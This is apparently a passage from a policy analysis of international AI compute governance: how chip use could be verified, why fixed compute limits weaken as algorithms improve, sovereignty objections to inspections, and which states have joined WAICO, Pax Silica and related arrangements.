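If 5 per cent of a site's chips are compromised, a random sample of 60 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the site has 20,000 chips or 200,000. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a compromised chip. The method also cannot detect undeclared sites, which were the problem in Iraq.

A more ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would build verification into the hardware by sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. The second processor could certify that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount or the model itself. Opening the case would erase the secret keys that make the certificates valid. The design would be public so that rival governments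 could each check it for hidden weaknesses.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of such hardware is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure. Ansari thinks the hardware only has to make tampering expensive or leave evidence of it. A well-equipped state laboratory could probably defeat one chip, but it could not afford to take apart thousands individually. He considers a secret flaw added at the factory a more serious threat, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

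Ansari expects the most important tools to take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. He puts the total at six to eight years or more, so the tools would be in wide use by roughly 2032 to 2034 if work began when he wrote. He also estimates that chipmaking may remain concentrated enough for a few governments to require these tools until somewhere between 2032 and 2036. The tools could therefore arrive just as those governments lose the power to require them.

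A treaty signed in 2026 would therefore have to rely on site visits, company records and intelligence. These could enforce a limit on large, known data centres fairly well, but could not reliably show what a secretive state was training or whether it had a hidden cluster.

### Chips and fissile material

Belfield thinks AI chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. But chips are much harder to track after they leave the factory. Plutonium gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up, while a crate of AI chips looks like any other crate of electronics.

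A few missing AI chips matter very little, whereas even a small loss of plutonium matters because the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. But the number of chips needed to reach a treaty's computing limit is still small compared with the number already in circulation. A cluster of a thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations in 29 days. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips have already been smuggled into China to build 660 such clusters. A treaty that tracked only new chips would miss all of them, so Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to search for existing stocks.

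The short useful life of AI chips strengthens the case for controlling their supply. A chip falls behind within a few years, whereas plutonium stays usable for thousands, so withdrawing supply should hurt an AI developer sooner than it would hurt a country with a stock of plutonium.

Civilian use makes AI chips harder to control than nuclear fuel. Most power reactors run on uranium that is too weakly enriched for a bomb, so inspectors can allow the fuel and concentrate on the plants that could enrich it further. The same AI chips can run a model for a hospital and train a dangerous one later that day, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. That would bring them much closer to commercial and military secrets. A trained model can also be copied as data, so a spy could steal it without removing any chips.

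### Why a fixed compute limit gets weaker

Better software makes the problem harder every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^24 / 3^t after t years. The table applies this formula to a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest their draft would leave unmonitored, again running at 40 per cent of top speed.

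| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 201 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7 days |

After five years, anyone with a small cluster could do in a week what the treaty bans today. Progress could be slower, particularly if the ban on research worked. It could also jump, as it did with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which by one estimate cut the compute required by a factor of seven. No similar trend has reduced the plutonium needed for a bomb by a factor of a thousand.

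*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would revise the limit whenever a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. This is sensible while the limit applies only to large data centres. It stops working once ordinary computers can train a dangerous model, because no inspectorate could watch them all. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on research responds to this problem, but it would mean policing what scientists think about and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

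Developers can also adapt existing models, which according to Ansari typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train them. For DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download, that would be at most 4 × 10^22 operations, or about ten weeks on 16 H100s. A limit on new training would therefore slow progress at the frontier more effectively than it would prevent misuse of open-weight models.

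### Inspection and sovereignty

Many governments would object that foreign inspectors in a data centre violate their sovereignty. States increasingly run their hospitals, banks and armed forces on computers in data centres, so an inspector could learn a great deal about them. Such objections have stopped agreements before. Belfield writes that Soviet opposition to on-site inspections held up Cold War arms control, and that American drug companies later lobbied against inspections for biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets.

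The usual reply is that agreeing to inspections is itself an exercise of sovereignty. This argument is much older than the Nicaragua judgment. In 1923 Germany argued that a treaty could not oblige it to let a ship carrying arms through the Kiel Canal. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany and called the right to make such commitments "an attribute of State sovereignty". The IAEA likewise inspects under agreements that governments have signed.

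The reply is legally correct but less convincing when a few countries control all the best chips. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force, but does not extend that rule to economic pressure. A small country that accepts inspectors because it has no other source of chips has therefore given valid consent, though it may feel it had little choice. It is likely to comply grudgingly and look for another supplier.

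Remote control of chips raises a stronger objection than inspection does. IAEA inspectors can report what they find, but they cannot switch off a reactor. Some of the hardware in Ansari's review would let an outside authority disable a country's chips, so a government that agreed to this in peacetime might lose the use of them during a crisis. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could share control over the rules, so that no single rival could change them. Few governments would put military systems under such an arrangement, even if they had a vote on the rules.

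Indian officials called the NPT "nuclear apartheid" because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons and did not oblige them to accept the inspections it required of everyone else. Applying the same inspections to every country would answer part of this complaint. A chip treaty that inspected buyers in Jakarta and Nairobi but not developers in California would repeat the NPT's inequality. Scher and colleagues' plan is fairer than the NPT in this respect, since it would mainly inspect American and Chinese data centres, though the same two countries would also run the Council.

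## Which states join which arrangements

No government has signed an AI treaty modelled on the NPT, so the best guide to what states would accept is what they have already joined. The table covers fifteen states and takes Pax Silica membership from the list of 24 members in Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026).

| State | WAICO | Pax Silica | Council of Europe convention | Safety institute network | November 2026 chip rule |
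|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Founder | No | No | No | Arms-embargoed |
| United States | No | Leader | Signed | Member | Wrote the rule |
| India | No | Member | No | No | Not listed |
| Brazil | Founder | No | No | No | Licence required |
| Indonesia | Founder | No | No | No | Licence required |
| Malaysia | Founder | No | No | No | Licence required |
| Singapore | Considering | Member | No | Member | Licence required |
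| United Arab Emirates | No | Member | No | No | Not listed |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No | No | Not listed |
| Kazakhstan | Founder | Member | No | No | Not listed |
| Kenya | Founder | No | No | Member | Not listed |
| South Africa | Founder | No | No | No | Not listed |
| Japan | No | Member | Signed | Member | Not listed |
| United Kingdom | No | Member | Signed | Member | Not listed |
| France | No | Through the EU | Through the EU | Member | Not listed |

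"Not listed" means only that a country is not under an arms embargo and is not one of the five for which the rule now requires licences. Saudi Arabia already needed licences, and the United Arab Emirates has its own terms, which exempt approved companies. France did not itself sign the Pax Silica declaration, but the European Commission signed for the whole EU, according to Zerkalo's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026), an Azerbaijani news report. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Britain signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 along with the EU and the United States.

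### What a signature costs

Joining WAICO commits a government to very little. *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority"), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (Sytnik, 2026), summarises the agreement, which Russia's Foreign Ministry has published. Members pay an annual contribution, and each has one vote on the Council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. A member could be outvoted on a testing standard, but the others would have trouble making it comply because the agreement has no compulsory arbitration. The agreement also lets members join rival groups.

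The rank of the official who signed is weak evidence of how much a government cares. Pakistan and Laos sent deputy prime ministers to Shanghai in July. Two weeks later, Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while Vietnam sent the acting head of its embassy, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Many signatories have not yet ratified.

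A state's signature can also remain in place after its policy changes. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under the Biden administration, so its signature is almost no guide to what the Trump administration would accept.

China has since invited the EU to join WAICO, Zerkalo reports. In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Joining would not require the EU or the United States to change how its developers test models.

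### How many founders had a choice

Katten's list of countries under American arms embargoes includes eight of WAICO's 29 founders: Belarus, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela. American companies can sell these countries almost no advanced chips, whatever terms the countries offer to accept, so they were not turning down an American agreement when they signed a Chinese one.

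Seven founders had no conditional offer, but China had a narrow one. Since January 2026 it has been able to buy H200-class chips case by case, on conditions set out in the Federal Register. For each type of chip, a supplier may ship to China and Macau at most half the number it sells for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen remote users.

The other 21 legally had a choice. The Congo among them is Congo-Brazzaville, according to SESEC, not the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is under embargo. Including later signatories adds Iran and Sudan to the embargoed group, for a total of ten of the 37 members SESEC lists.

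Twenty-one is still a generous count of the governments that weighed two real offers. An American company is free to build a data centre in Lesotho, for example, but nobody appears to have proposed one, and Pax Silica has no African member. On a stricter test, four founders clearly had two offers to weigh. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil could buy American chips fairly freely at the time, and Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica a month earlier.

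Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences for those chips, but this does not look like punishment for joining WAICO. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites the risk of smuggling, and it put the same requirement on Singapore and Thailand, which have not signed. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil did not give up American chips by signing, and they could take Chinese training as well, so their signatures don't show that they object to conditions.

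### Political system and dependence on chips

Political system only partly explains which states join which arrangements. WAICO's founders include Russia and Belarus, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, which choose their governments in contested elections. Pax Silica includes two Gulf monarchies and Kazakhstan. Most signatories of the Council of Europe convention are democracies, but a treaty on human rights and elections was always likely to attract them. For WAICO, political system probably matters most through American embargoes, because none of the eight embargoed founders is a functioning democracy.

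States that depend on American chips ought to be more likely to join Pax Silica and less likely to join WAICO. The United Arab Emirates fits this pattern well. It did not sign at the Shanghai ceremony, which took place about a week after G42's nine-month exemption from chip licences began.

Malaysia is an exception, because it signed even though its data centres depend on American chips and it ranks fourth in the world in net exports of AI-related hardware, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Starr cites. It may have felt freer to sign than the UAE, which had an approval to lose, because it was not waiting for a decision from Washington. Dependence seems to restrain a government mainly when such a decision is pending.

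Two countries are limited evidence, but the November rule offers a test. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now have licence applications at stake, which BIS will judge partly on how far each government cooperates. If dependence works this way, the three should be slow to ratify the WAICO agreement, and quick ratification would mean the explanation is probably wrong.

### Outside options

WAICO has almost no conditions, and members keep their alternatives, so by the earlier inequality even a small benefit should be enough to make a state join. That fits the membership, which is mostly poor and middle-income states, because a few training places are useful to a country like Ethiopia but not to one like Japan.

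Officials mostly cite the benefits of membership as their reason for joining. Ethiopia's innovation ministry presented it as a way to strengthen the country's technology partnerships, according to *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026). Indonesia's deputy communications minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, spoke of "equitable technology transfer". Indonesia also gained a say in international rules before finishing its own, as Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Indonesia Joins China-Initiated AI Body as Its Own Rulebook Takes Shape* notes. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told reporters that membership would help promote Russian AI abroad, though countries such as Zambia may prefer a free Chinese model.

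The inequality does not explain well who stayed out. Roughly a hundred developing countries have not signed, although most would gain something. Some may be waiting to see whether WAICO delivers what it promises. India's reasons are more political. Sytnik argues that India wants to speak for developing countries itself and might join if WAICO gave members real influence. At the summit India hosted in September, the BRICS countries praised China's annual AI conference but did not mention WAICO, even though seven of the eleven had signed.

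How good a state's alternatives are is a better guide to whether it will accept conditions. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money and electricity but no alternative to American chips on the scale they want, and both have agreed to American security and reporting terms.

### Avoiding a choice

Many governments say they do not want to pick a side. Okun and Viterale write in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that Southeast Asian countries have told Washington and Beijing this for more than a decade. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that AI was a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition, according to Caixin Global. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the OECD-linked Global Partnership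 on AI.

Of the 23 individual countries in Pax Silica, only Kazakhstan has also joined WAICO. WAICO lists 37 members, about a fifth of the world's states, and at that rate about four of the Pax Silica countries would have joined. WAICO is open to all states, so the other 22 could have signed but have not, though Singapore is considering it.

Hedging is also hard to test as an explanation, because almost any behaviour can count as hedging, so it cannot predict what a country will do. It fits Kazakhstan, which joined both groups; Bangladesh, which became an observer at WAICO; and Egypt, which joined neither. Sytnik suggests Egypt wanted to keep its choice between Chinese and American offers open.

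It works better in some regions than in others:

- In Southeast Asia, seven countries have signed the WAICO agreement, and several of them also want American chips. This is the clearest case of hedging.
- In the Gulf, Oman joined WAICO, while the UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica. Saudi Arabia joined neither and deals directly with American companies. The two members of Pax Silica look more like committed customers than hedgers.
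- In Africa, thirteen states have signed the WAICO agreement and none belongs to Pax Silica. Most of them took the only membership on offer. Kenya, which also tests models with Western institutes, is closer to a real hedger.
- In Latin America, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama are in Pax Silica, and Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Dominica are in WAICO. Three of those five are under American embargo, so Brazil is the only large country there with much room to hedge.

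It may become harder for states to join both arrangements. Sytnik reports that the United States has drafted a warning that Pax Silica members could lose their place if they also join the Chinese system. Kazakhstan would be the first test case. The threat is fairly weak because Pax Silica gives members contacts and help with investment, but no right to chips. It would be much stronger if the United States tied it to chip export licences.

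### Who would accept security conditions

The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, which include India, Japan, Singapore, the UAE and Britain, are the states most likely to accept security terms. According to the text Tulsa Today published, they endorsed "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" on sensitive technology. Their actions are better evidence than the text. The UAE company G42 removed its Huawei equipment, and Singapore has helped American officials carry out checks. Confidence should be high for both countries, and for Japan and Britain as close American allies, but a little lower for India, which has more reason to resist terms written in Washington. Saudi Arabia has not signed the declaration but will very probably keep accepting security terms while it wants chips. France would probably accept them too, as long as the EU helped write them.

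Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand will probably comply with the rule (moderate confidence). Their governments have promised to cooperate or are studying it, and they can't buy comparable chips in quantity elsewhere. But they also earn money from Chinese tenants. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told Okun and Viterale that Washington is telling chip buyers "you can't have Chinese customers, period". He expects the burden to grow until companies have to choose between the chips and their Chinese customers. Four more bills on chip security are waiting for a vote in Congress.

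China could penalise compliance with the American terms. Okun and Viterale recall that South Korean companies suffered after their government accepted an American missile defence system. If China treated Malaysian data centres the same way, Malaysia might do only the minimum to enforce the American terms.

Brazil, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are harder to predict. All four would probably accept a ban on resale in return for a large supply of chips, though this is a guess based on their lack of alternatives. Kazakhstan has signed the Pax Silica declaration but not the more detailed one from San Francisco, and it has long borders with China and Russia.

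### Who would accept safety inspection

No state in the table has let foreign inspectors into a data centre to check how a developer trains a model, so predictions about inspections are less certain. France comes closest because its developers already answer to an outside body, the European Commission, which can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Britain, Japan and Singapore have institutes that test models alongside foreign partners. All four states might accept inspections if the largest developers faced the same ones. Confidence is moderate for France and low to moderate for the other three, because joint tests of a downloadable model reveal far less than a visit to a data centre.

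The UAE would probably accept inspectors if its access to chips depended on it. It is already considering letting its main AI company become American, which would be a bigger concession. Saudi Arabia's position is similar, but neither government has faced a demand for inspectors, so confidence in these predictions is moderate at best.

Nuclear history gives only weak evidence about which arrangements other states would join, because it involved different governments and a different technology. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and opened its facilities to inspectors, and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory. Brazil has refused an agreement that would give nuclear inspectors wider access, and in 2004 it hid parts of its enrichment machines from them. India keeps some reactors open to inspectors and others closed, and would probably want the same division for data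 centres.

Kenya and most other African members of WAICO might agree easily because they have few large data centres to inspect. For the same reason, their agreement would do little for safety.

The United States and China would currently accept neither kind of condition from the other, except where China buys a limited number of chips on American terms. Washington wants no international body supervising American AI. The statement from China's July conference supported guardrails for frontier models, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, but China has not offered to let outsiders check its own models. Russia and the other embargoed states have no reason to admit inspectors if they would get no chips in return. Confidence is high that all these refusals will last for the next year or two, though a bargain that bound Washington and Beijing equally could change both their positions.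 Until then, inspections in every other country would cover less than a fifth of the world's AI compute.
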